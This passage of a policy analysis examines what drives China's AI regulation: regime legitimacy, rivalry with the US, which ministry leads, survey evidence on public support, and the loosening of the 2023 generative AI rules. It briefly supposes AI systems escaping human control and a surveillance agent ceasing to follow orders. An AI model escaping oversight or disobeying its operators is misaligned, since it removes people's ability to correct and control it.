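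A state could restrict frontier AI and still keep its surveillance systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, concludes that the features that support authoritarian rule do not necessarily require very accurate or advanced AI. The evidence in *AI-tocracy* therefore shows why China would protect its surveillance industry, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would treat a general-purpose model that might escape human control.

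Not everyone accepts that AI systems are becoming agents in this sense. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, identifies eight speakers who argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own and that the danger comes from human misuse. A ruler who agreed would worry about what dissidents, criminals and foreign spies could do with AI, and might strictly control users but see little need to limit the models themselves.

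Surveillance also gives the state a reason to turn its tools into agents. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that when officials must check every alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. An agent that investigated the alerts and acted on them would clear the backlog, but it would also replace the officials best placed to notice if the system stopped following orders.

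## The view that rivalry, ministries and beliefs about AI matter more

A government could race ahead with AI, or restrict it, for reasons that have little to do with how it justifies its rule. It may fear another state, its policy may depend on which ministry is in charge, or its officials may not expect AI to become dangerous and so see nothing to restrict. People who favour these explanations accept that China's leaders want to stay in power, but think this fact alone is little help in predicting what China will do about AI.

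### A race between states

On the rivalry view, a state develops AI quickly because it fears that another state will develop it first, and any kind of government in its position would do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

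Such a race can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose each state that races adds a danger that takes 2 points from both states, and a lead gives 3 points to the state that has it and takes 3 from the other. The table shows one state's results with these invented numbers, and then with a lead worth only 1 point.

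| Value of a lead | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hold back | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | Race | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | Hold back | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | Race | −1 | −4 |

If a lead is worth 3 points, both states race and each ends up with −4 instead of 0. If a lead is worth 1 point, each state does better by holding back, even if the other races. These results depend on the value of a lead and not on the type of government.

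Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, thinks a lead in AI is worth little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow development considerably, and if the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three premises, and disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) puts China about half a year behind, a lead that could still matter if AI begins to speed up its own development.

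Abiri's case against the second premise is weaker. It relies on research into environmental rules, which often did little harm to competitiveness. A carmaker that must cut emissions can keep selling cars, but a laboratory that must delay its next model loses time by definition.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, takes a middle position. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen specialists, he calls the prisoner's dilemma real but doubts that superintelligence would let one country permanently dominate the other.

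Some of the fear behind the race came from people with a commercial interest in spreading it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match human experts in most fields. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. Transformer accepts that other people who warned of a race were sincere.

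Fear of a rival can start a race even when the fear is exaggerated. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American government's new AI plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

Abiri sees a comparable pattern in China, where Xi called in 2018 for the country to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, but admits that the evidence is more circumstantial because the leadership deliberates in private. Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led race to AGI would probably require. The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries can use at once. VandeHei, by contrast, reports that both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to set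 the world's standards and win economically and militarily. Chinese leaders could hold both views if they think the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely.

If rivalry drives policy, China's willingness to restrict AI should depend on how far behind the United States its leaders think it is and on what the United States does, and much less on China's own growth rate. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), China's confidence in its technology and its economic growth moved together from 2017 until early 2025, so nobody could separate their effects on policy. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while the economy remained weak. The government could now accept stricter rules if it worried mainly about rivals, but not if it worried mainly about growth.

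### Is prestige a source of legitimacy?

Success against rivals can help justify a government's rule. Zhao counts the ability to defend territory as part of a government's performance, and Zhang includes nationalism among the sources of the Party's legitimacy. If Chinese citizens would blame the Party for losing to the United States in AI, competing with the United States is also a way for the Party to keep their support.

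Prestige, however, requires an audience. A government that wanted prestige would favour achievements its citizens could see, such as a world-famous model, and would gain none from a secret military system. A government that feared a rival would pay for the secret system and keep competing even if the public lost interest. It therefore makes sense to treat prestige as another source of legitimacy, and to count as rivalry only the fears that would influence officials even if no citizen knew about the contest.

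### Which ministry leads

A censor and an economic planner would probably write different rules for the same technology. If so, China's AI policy should change when a different ministry takes the lead, even if the Party's need for public support stays the same.

The lead agency on AI policy in China has changed more than once. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran AI policy after 2017 and mostly promoted the industry. The CAC took over around 2020 and wrote rules to protect the Party's control of information. In July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) still called the CAC the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance, but the NDRC was already gaining influence.

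Part of the NDRC's rise is on the public record. It was the second of seven bodies to sign the final 2023 measures on generative AI, after the CAC. Signature order is a sign of influence in China, and the Carnegie Endowment adds that such rankings affect budgets and careers. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus. In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC, which took over some of the CAC's power over data. The new administration's first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan suggests in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that this may have been a political compromise.

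The remaining evidence is secondhand. Sheehan reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's top leaders asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, without announcing it. Sheehan has heard, but cannot confirm, that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group of several ministries. Sheehan was also told that ministries competed to control China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that the resulting association sits under the NDRC. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan says the leadership turned to the NDRC because it decided that it could not leave AI mainly to a content regulator focused on control.

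That motive is a problem for the bureaucratic explanation, because if the leaders promoted the NDRC to get more development, the ministries were carrying out a change of priorities that began above them. The CAC may also have softened its rules before it had a coordinator to answer to. Its April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible. The CAC dropped that demand by July, after objections from scholars and lobbying by companies such as Baidu. Sheehan thinks the leadership probably gave the NDRC its coordinating role in the second half of 2023.

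The ministries' views can also change. Sheehan reports that the CAC now offers to help companies comply, while the NDRC, which has to think about employment, is said to be growing more worried about AI. The choice of ministry may matter more for narrower questions. Sheehan suggests that American officials talk to the CAC about mandatory tests of frontier models and to the NDRC about AI policy in general. China's choice of negotiators could therefore affect which risks the two countries discuss.

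### What laboratories and officials expect

Officials have no reason to restrict AI over a danger they do not believe in. In the first example of the restriction condition, the ruler restricts AI only if p, the chance of a serious AI event, is above about 7%. A ruler who puts p at 1% expects the rule to save 0.15 points and lose 1 point, so he does not restrict AI. Two governments with the same need for growth and the same fear of disorder could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about p.

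China's main policy documents do not suggest that its leaders expect a sudden leap in AI. Transformer notes that AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI, and that China's political leaders have not done so. Some Chinese commentators also doubt AI's economic promise. In an article described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy spending on AI has produced few efficiency gains outside the information technology sector.

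Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to building AGI. Chorzempa, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and that some talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The companies also think they can use American laboratories' work on alignment and security, which would make the danger seem like a problem for others to solve.

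Many Chinese researchers expect a slower route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that they tend to imagine it emerging through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a rapid explosion in software. People who expect the slower route will expect more time to notice problems and respond.

In September 2026 VandeHei concluded that the Chinese government had little concern about rogue AI and worried mainly about AI turning against the regime. That month Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, had warned that AI could be used to wage "cognitive warfare" against China and threaten its political and ideological security.

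VandeHei's conclusion soon needed qualifying. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to expect AGI but not superintelligence. People who expect AI to match human experts but not surpass them by much have less reason to fear losing control of it.

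Believing in very powerful AI does not necessarily lead to restriction, either. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to become a serious competitor once it "wakes up to AGI". If China's leaders raised their estimate of p from 1% to 10%, but also decided that they would lose 2 points by falling behind instead of 1, a rule that saved them 1.5 points would still not be worth adopting. The belief explanation predicts that policy will change when officials change their minds, but predicting the direction also requires some account of what they want.

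Beliefs about AI may also depend on legitimacy. A government that has promised growth from AI has a motive to doubt warnings that would require it to slow down.

### Can the legitimacy account be wrong?

In *State, society, and market*, the legal scholars Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu object that many Western scholars trace everything China does to the survival of the regime. In the explanations they criticize, China helps the economy because growth keeps the Party legitimate, strengthens surveillance to keep control, and adopts policies that ordinary people like because contented citizens do not rebel. Chen and Xu call this confirmation bias, because researchers seize on whatever fits the hypothesis and leave out the rest.

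Chen and Xu themselves also point to social and commercial pressures. They argue that Chinese platforms often police false content more strictly than the law requires because business partners dislike being associated with falsehood. The terms of service for Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, forbid content damaging to international peace, and Chen and Xu could find no obvious legal source for this ban. The state has also prohibited companies from using algorithms to charge loyal customers more, after widespread public anger.

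Performance legitimacy could easily explain the pricing example, since a government that needs public support has good reason to act on public anger. Chen and Xu object to how easily the theory explains such cases. But their own account has a similar weakness, because some mixture of state, society and market could explain almost any rule. They also studied the protection of minors and the control of content, where parents and advertisers have strong views. In the cases Chen and Xu describe, neither group has put comparable pressure on the government over frontier AI.

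The criticism does apply to the growth and control views when people use them together, because anyone can attribute a lenient rule to growth and a strict one to fear. The restriction condition doesn't prevent this, since a person can choose c and d afterwards to fit whatever the government did. A single case can settle little. For example, Zhang connects the milder rules of 2023 with the pursuit of growth, Abiri connects them with rivalry, and Sheehan connects them with the leadership's alarm at falling behind.

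The best reply is to say in advance which findings would count against the legitimacy account.

| Finding | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Support for the Party holds up through a long slump | The claim that its legitimacy depends heavily on growth |
| AI rules tighten in a slump without any new threat to order | The growth view |
| Leaders treat loss of control as a threat to their rule, have a workable way to reduce it, and do nothing | The control view |
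| China imposes costly safety rules on an industry it needs, without public anger or a threat to the Party | Both views |
| Elected governments with similar rivals and similar beliefs about AI make the same choices | The claim that the source of a government's legitimacy matters |

These tests work only if researchers establish the supposed cause separately from the policy. For example, someone who attributes a strict rule to fear of unrest should have evidence of that fear from before the government wrote the rule.

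## Does support for the Chinese government depend on growth?

People who expect China to resist limits on AI assume that the Party would lose public support if the economy slowed. They usually also assume that China's leaders believe this and make policy accordingly. Some of these assumptions could be true without the others. The public might keep supporting the Party through a slump even if its leaders fear otherwise, or the leaders might recognize the danger and still give another goal priority.

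The argument about AI assumes that China's leaders believe their survival depends on growth and are ready to act on that belief. The belief doesn't strictly have to be true, because a government that held it wrongly would resist limits on AI just as hard. But leaders who watch public opinion closely are unlikely to stay wrong for decades, so it matters whether support really follows growth.

### Satisfaction held up while growth halved

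Harvard's Ash Center ran the longest independent series of surveys on how Chinese citizens see their government. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight waves between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews. The share of people satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

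Support for the Chinese government does not seem to follow the growth rate. Official growth fell from about 14% in 2007 to 6.7% in 2016, but satisfaction with the central government barely changed (92.3% and 93.1%), and satisfaction with township governments rose by nearly ten percentage points. However, an economy growing at 6.7% a year still doubles in about eleven years. The surveys show that people tolerate slower growth, which is much easier to accept than no growth. The surveys also left out migrant workers, who are often among the first to lose their jobs in a downturn.

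Some of the movement may be noise. Satisfaction with township governments rose from 54.8% in January 2015 to 70.2% in March 2016, and the economy didn't change enough in those fourteen months to explain the increase.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that people's views respond to real changes in their material well-being, so a weaker economy could undermine support. Their best evidence concerns public services. Between 2005 and 2011, the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% to 82.8%. Between 2003 and 2016, poorer rural residents raised their rating of township government by 0.76 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.42 points among richer rural residents. Most such differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for road quality, the gap between urban and rural incomes, and local spending on education, health and welfare.

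Growth helped to pay for those services, so people may have been rewarding the government for growth indirectly. This indirect link is looser, though, because a government can maintain its spending on clinics through a moderate slowdown, at least until its debts force cuts.

Views of corruption have even less to do with growth. In 2011, 35.4% of respondents thought local officials were clean. By 2016, after Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption, 65.3% did, even though the economy had slowed.

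All these figures measure satisfaction, which is different from believing that the Party has a right to rule. Satisfaction should be more sensitive to a bad year than that belief is. If satisfaction barely changed when growth halved, the belief probably didn't change much either.

### How a list experiment works

These conclusions depend on people giving honest answers. An article in China Leadership Monitor points out that some Chinese citizens may treat a survey as a test with a right answer, and that online respondents cannot know whether the government will see their answers. Researchers try to avoid this problem with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it.

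Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements, such as "I trust my neighbours", and report only how many they agree with, which averages 1.8. The second group does the same with those three statements plus "I trust the central government", and its average is 2.5. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. The extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% of people trust the central government. If 90% say they do when asked directly, direct questions overstate trust by about 20 points.

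The method protects people only if their totals don't reveal their view of the government. Agreeing with all four statements does reveal it, so researchers look for harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China. They found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the question. In the version published in 2019, they estimated that direct questions overstated confidence in the central government by 25 points.

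*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government, compared with 76.7% in the list experiment. For local government, the figures were 72.3% and 67%. China had just removed the two-term limit on its presidency. Among people who took a side on that decision, 59.6% openly supported it, while the list experiment put support at about 37%, with a margin of error wide enough to include a majority. Nicholson and Huang take this as a sign that people will criticise the government when they feel safe, which makes the majority trust found in the same experiment more believable.

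The lowest estimates come from two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, which Carter, Carter and Schick ran in June and November 2020. More than 90% of respondents openly supported Xi. The list experiments put support at 65–70%, according to *Support for government in China*, Hickel's review of these studies. Carter and colleagues regard even this as an upper limit, since people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. They also found that about 40% of people avoided protest out of fear, though only 8% of those who openly ruled out protest gave fear as the reason.

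The table adds two earlier studies, by Wenfang Tang and by Li, Shi and Zhu, as Nicholson and Huang and Hickel report them.

| Study | What people were asked about | Support in the list experiment | Overstatement in direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2016) | Trust in central government | 88% | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019 version) | Confidence in central government | 66% | 25 points |
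| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in central government | 77% | 14 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | Nearly 30 points |

Tang's result stands out partly because interviewers questioned respondents face to face, which made it easier to reach a representative sample but harder to offer anonymity. Interviewers in surveys of this kind have reported seeing people count the items on their fingers. The other four surveys were online, and most of their samples were younger and better educated than the population, though Carter and colleagues set quotas to match the census.

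All five studies find majority support, but a government with 65% support has much less room to lose support than one with 93%. The high figures in direct surveys are therefore a poor reason to think that the Party could easily withstand a decade of poor growth.

### Exaggeration also distorts the link with growth

Overstatement makes it harder to tell whether richer people or richer years bring more support, because people don't all exaggerate by the same amount. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government and people with low incomes did not. Robinson and Tannenberg also found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. A direct survey could therefore make richer people look more supportive when they are only more cautious about what they say, perhaps because they have more to lose.

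This problem affects the evidence on public services too. Other researchers came to doubt earlier findings that better social welfare makes people trust local officials more, after comparing direct answers with answers to a list experiment. The Ash Center's results on services come from direct questions, so they may have the same problem. But satisfaction rose fastest among poorer people, who exaggerated least in Nicholson and Huang's survey, and this counts in favour of the Ash Center's results.

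Fear can also change over time. A nationwide survey happened to be under way in 2006 when the Party purged the leadership of Shanghai. Researchers used it to estimate people's real views and found that, after the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose sharply while actual support fell. If a government became more repressive during a slump, surveys could show steady or rising support even as its actual support declined.

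List experiments would need to be very large to track real support through a slump. In the invented example above, if people's totals typically differ from the average by 0.8, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Comparing two such surveys, one before a slowdown and one after it, has a margin of about 10 points, so it could not reliably detect a real fall of 5 points. In any case, all five studies in the table rely on surveys from 2020 or earlier.

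### What else people judge a government by

An analysis of data from the Asian Barometer, a survey of political attitudes across Asia, found no strong evidence that support for the Party depended highly or exclusively on economic performance or on nationalism. It attributed support more to traditional ideas about what makes a government legitimate and to people's views of the political system itself. The political scientist Andrew Nathan finds in *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy* that people in Asia with traditional social values tend to see their government as more legitimate, while those with liberal democratic values tend to see it as less legitimate. Liberal values are spreading as countries modernise, so support could erode even during an economic boom.

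This counts against the simplest version of the growth view, but less than it seems to. Tradition and performance are hard to separate in China, because the Confucian idea of *minben*, described earlier, is that rulers should be judged by how well the people live. And a survey taken while most incomes are rising can't show much about how a collapse would affect support. If nearly everyone is doing better, growth won't explain why some people support the government and others don't, even if all of them would turn against it in a depression.

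People also distinguish between kinds of economic performance. Eaton and Hasmath's *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (2020) cites a nationwide survey in which public security, safety and legal order mattered more than growth to whether people judged the government trustworthy. In Eaton and Hasmath's own telephone survey of 1,025 residents of six cities, from late 2015 to early 2016, 58% agreed that state-owned companies must control sectors vital to the economy and national security, but 69% said corruption was a major problem in those companies. Younger people were more critical of how the state managed the economy, and Eaton and Hasmath attribute this partly to growing up in more secure times.

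If public support depends more on order than on growth, a government that wanted only to be popular would sometimes give up growth to preserve order. That favours the control view, at least for risks that people would experience as disorder.

*Looking forward and looking backward* provides evidence that people's economic judgements do affect their support for the regime. Their view of the national economy had more effect than their view of their own household's finances, but support was weaker when the two views diverged. AI could cause such a divergence if it raised national output while many families lost income. A government that pursued AI to win public support would then have to care about who gained from it as well as how much the economy grew.

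### Can good news replace growth?

If people respond to what they hear about the economy, the Party might keep their support through a slump by reporting good news. Xiang and Neo tested this in an online experiment with 2,186 people in June 2021 (*Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, 2024). Half read about the economy and half read about air pollution. Within each half, one group read neutral information, another also read a favourable official claim that independent researchers had disputed, and a third read the claim followed by a correction.

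The economic claim was that China had grown by 6.7% in 2016 and still had strong momentum. People who read it rated the economy 8.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the neutral group did, and their support for the government was 6.6 points higher. The other claim, that fine-particle pollution in Beijing had fallen by 4% in 2014, raised support by 9.6 points. Corrections from well-regarded researchers removed only part of these gains, leaving support 4.1 points above the neutral group for the economic claim and 7 points above it for the pollution claim.

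This is the best evidence here that beliefs about performance cause expressed support, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It also suggests that the Party can gain some of the support that growth would bring even when the economy isn't growing. But participants answered immediately after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. The size of the effect is a little surprising, since the growth figure was more than four years old. Xiang and Neo accept that some participants may have taken the official claim as a hint about the answer the government wanted. Among participants who were not Party members, correcting the economic claim returned support to a level that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the neutral group's.

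People also compare propaganda about the economy with their own experience. Someone who has lost a job and hears every evening that the country is thriving may conclude that they aren't sharing in its success. The findings of *Looking forward and looking backward* imply that this gap between the country's fortunes and their own would itself weaken support.

### Opinion since growth slowed

*China from the Ground Up*, by Liu, Guang and colleagues, describes sixteen online surveys by the China Data Lab at the University of California, San Diego. The surveys ran from May 2019 to January 2024, when growth was slower, and each had about 1,000 urban respondents. In September 2022, at the height of China's zero-Covid policy, the share of respondents with a job fell sharply, and the share whose income did not cover their expenses reached a record high. Trust in the central government fell to its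 lowest recorded level that year, though it was still about 7 out of 10.

On average, people still rated their pride in the political system, and their confidence that it could solve the country's problems, at about 4 out of 5, about 0.2 points below the peak in late 2021 and early 2022. The fall fits the idea that support follows people's economic fortunes, but it is small, and lockdowns may have caused it directly. People confined to their homes had reasons to be angry unrelated to GDP, and some joined the protests of late 2022.

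How people feel about the economy itself is harder to determine. BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy* describes a survey that found people had grown pessimistic about their prospects, and a record of protests that showed more incidents driven by economic grievances. The East Asian Institute (2025), a research centre in Singapore, similarly concluded in its review of 2024 that pessimism had replaced optimism. People had also become more likely to blame inequality on the system than on individual failings. This change could matter more to the Party than the pessimism, because people who blame the system for their poverty have a reason to blame those who run it.

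Yet a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey that began after the American tariffs of April 2025 found the Chinese public upbeat about the national economy and their own finances. The surveys asked different questions at different times, and the dispute with the United States may have made people more willing to speak well of their own country. The Council warns that China's closed media and the difficulty of finding a representative sample complicate such surveys.

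Support for the Chinese government has held up reasonably well, which counts against the claim that it depends heavily on growth. It doesn't refute the claim, because China has not had a long slump like Spain's after Franco. Official growth figures have been near 5% in recent years. We can only guess what would happen after several years of 1% growth and rising unemployment.

Even if support fell, the Party would not necessarily lose power. If 40% of people stay off the streets out of fear, the Party has protection that doesn't depend on its popularity. In the restriction condition, c is how much slower growth reduces the ruler's chance of staying in power, and no survey measures that. A ten-point fall in support might change nothing, or it might encourage rivals within the leadership to act.

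### What leaders believe and how they act

Chinese leaders seldom explain in public what they think keeps them in power, so most of the evidence about their beliefs is indirect. One source is the debate among Chinese scholars, some of whom advise the government. Bruce Gilley and Heike Holbig analysed articles on legitimacy from 2002 to 2007. Eaton and Hasmath report that half of the authors in that sample called growth a crucial part of the strategy for keeping the right to rule, while more than a third stressed social equality. Zeng's later study, *The Debate on Regime Legitimacy in China* (2014), covered articles from 2008 to 2012, and according to Eaton and Hasmath, only 21% of those authors saw growth as the key. The drop may be smaller than it looks, since "crucial" is a weaker description than "the key".

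These scholars recommended ideology, stronger institutions and social justice as alternatives. Gilley and Holbig concluded that ideology remained a leading strategy for maintaining the Party's legitimacy in the future, contrary to the common view that it had become an empty ritual. The Party's own claims have moved in a similar direction. Wang Qishan, for example, left growth out of his 2015 account of the Party's legitimacy.

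China's leaders may still think they depend on growth even if they talk about it less. A government that expects growth to slow has good reason to talk about something else, and the more it depends on growth, the stronger that reason is. Many of the scholars in Zeng's study wanted other foundations for legitimacy because they thought performance was a fleeting one.

China's leaders still make economic promises, including the goal of doubling GDP per person between 2020 and 2035. The government also likes evidence that its people are satisfied. Its Ministry of Commerce reposted the summary by Cunningham and colleagues in July 2020, the month it appeared. But the leaders, like the researchers, can't tell how much of a 93% approval rating is real. Because people who fear the government hide their discontent from it, its leaders may worry about a slowdown more than their true level of support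 would justify.

The East Asian Institute reports that by late September 2024 China's leaders had recognised a pressing need to change course on the economy. In December, their annual economic conference promised a more active policy for 2025, and the government announced the first significant pay rise for public employees in years. These steps are consistent with leaders acting out of fear of losing support, but elected governments also stimulate weak economies, and economists would recommend stimulus even to a ruler who had no such fear. The pay rise also did not require the government to give up any control.

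Decisions in which growth conflicts with another aim are more informative. In 2022 the leadership kept its zero-Covid controls while jobs and incomes fell, so its beliefs about growth and public support did not settle the policy. A limit on frontier AI would probably reduce household incomes much less in its first year than those controls did. Proponents of the growth view therefore have to explain why leaders who accepted the larger loss would refuse the smaller one. They could answer that the leaders saw Covid as an immediate danger and see loss of control over AI as a distant one, but then the decision depends on how leaders judge the danger at least as much as on their need for growth.

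## Have China's AI rules loosened when the economy weakened?

If China's leaders resist limits on AI because they need growth, their AI rules should have loosened whenever growth slowed. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that this is roughly what happened. In their account, the leadership tightens control when it thinks China's technology and economy are strong, because it can then accept losing some growth. When both look weak, it relaxes control to help companies catch up.

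### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide the record into four periods.

| Period | Economic growth | Main policies | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | National AI development plan, few rules | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC, with the NDRC gaining influence |
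| Since early 2025 | About 5% in 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Unclear |

The 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Cities and provinces competed to attract companies with subsidies and research parks, and China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Regulators mostly left the industry alone because they thought China was behind and because the technology was so new that few rules applied to it.

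By 2020 many in the Party believed China had caught up in AI. Chinese companies led the world market for facial recognition. Algorithms on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chose what hundreds of millions of people read and watched, and the Party worried that personalised feeds could push aside the stories officials wanted everyone to see. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, made platforms register their algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar material, took effect in January 2023 and required labels and real-name registration.

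Then the release of ChatGPT convinced China's leaders that they had fallen behind after all. American controls on chip exports, introduced in October 2022, threatened to widen the gap. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Officials began to assess new regulations for their effect on the economy, especially on business confidence. This shift is the most direct evidence in Singer and Sheehan's account that economic weakness changed how the government made rules.

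The fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI but the economy stayed weak.

### The platform crackdown

The harshest measures of the second period targeted technology companies in general. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. That July the government barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, which ruined a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

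Alibaba's fine was tiny compared with the fall in technology companies' market value, which Zhang put at more than $1 trillion. Singer and Sheehan think the leadership believed China could afford the damage because growth had rebounded and technology companies were worth so much to begin with.

The crackdown is good evidence that China's leaders will sometimes accept heavy losses in an industry they need. It is weaker evidence about AI, because they had several motives that would not necessarily lead a government to restrict a laboratory training a powerful model. Xi was campaigning against inequality under the slogan "common prosperity", and the Party wanted to display its authority before its hundredth anniversary in 2021.

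### What changed between April and July 2023

The interim measures on generative AI are the clearest case of loosening, because the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in April 2023 can be compared with the final text it published in July.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable |
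| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Required before any launch to the public | Required only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
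| Research and internal business use | No explicit exemption | Exempt unless offered to the public in China |
| Users' identity | Providers must ask for real names | No separate requirement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No separate fines, though existing laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" and not incite subversion | Unchanged |

The CAC relaxed the demands that were expensive or impossible for companies to meet and kept the political ones. It also promised help, such as shared computing power and public training data. This matches Zhang's description of a government that is strict about information and lenient towards industry.

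It is harder to show that the weak economy caused the change. The draft's standard of accuracy was impossible to meet, so even during a boom the government would have had to drop it or do without chatbots. Chinese regulators also soften drafts at other times. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final 2026 rules on AI companions relaxed several of the draft's requirements, although they strengthened the protection of children.

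The final 2023 rules were looser than the draft, but companies still ended the year with more obligations than they had at the start, because China previously had no regulation written specifically for generative AI. TC260, a technical committee associated with the CAC, then drew up detailed security requirements. Singer and Sheehan describe these as highly burdensome, though the requirements made it clearer to developers how to comply.

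Companies have nevertheless found it easier to get services registered. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's announcement of 20 November 2026, so the pace rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 43 a month since. The rise may instead reflect more applications, and the CAC's totals leave out any it refused.

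Singer and Sheehan suggest two reasons for the CAC's easing that have nothing to do with growth. One is that regulators have become more confident that companies can control what their models say. The other is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about the Tiananmen protests does much less damage than a social media post that millions share.

### Does growth explain the cycle?

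The first period fits poorly with the idea that growth drives the cycle. Growth was steadier and generally faster than in any later period, yet China had the fewest rules. Singer and Sheehan argue that China had few rules because the leadership thought its technology was behind. But if so, growth was strong while technological confidence was low before 2020, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two moved together until 2025.

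The second period fits the thesis little better. Regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew by 2.3%, the slowest rate in at least forty years. Growth averaged 5.3% a year across 2020 and 2021, which is below the rate of the first period and almost the same as the 5.4% of 2023, when the government was supposedly loosening its rules because the economy was weak. Defenders of the thesis can reply that China was recovering quickly by autumn 2020 and that leaders look ahead, but the 8.4% growth of 2021 was high partly because it followed a year of lockdowns.

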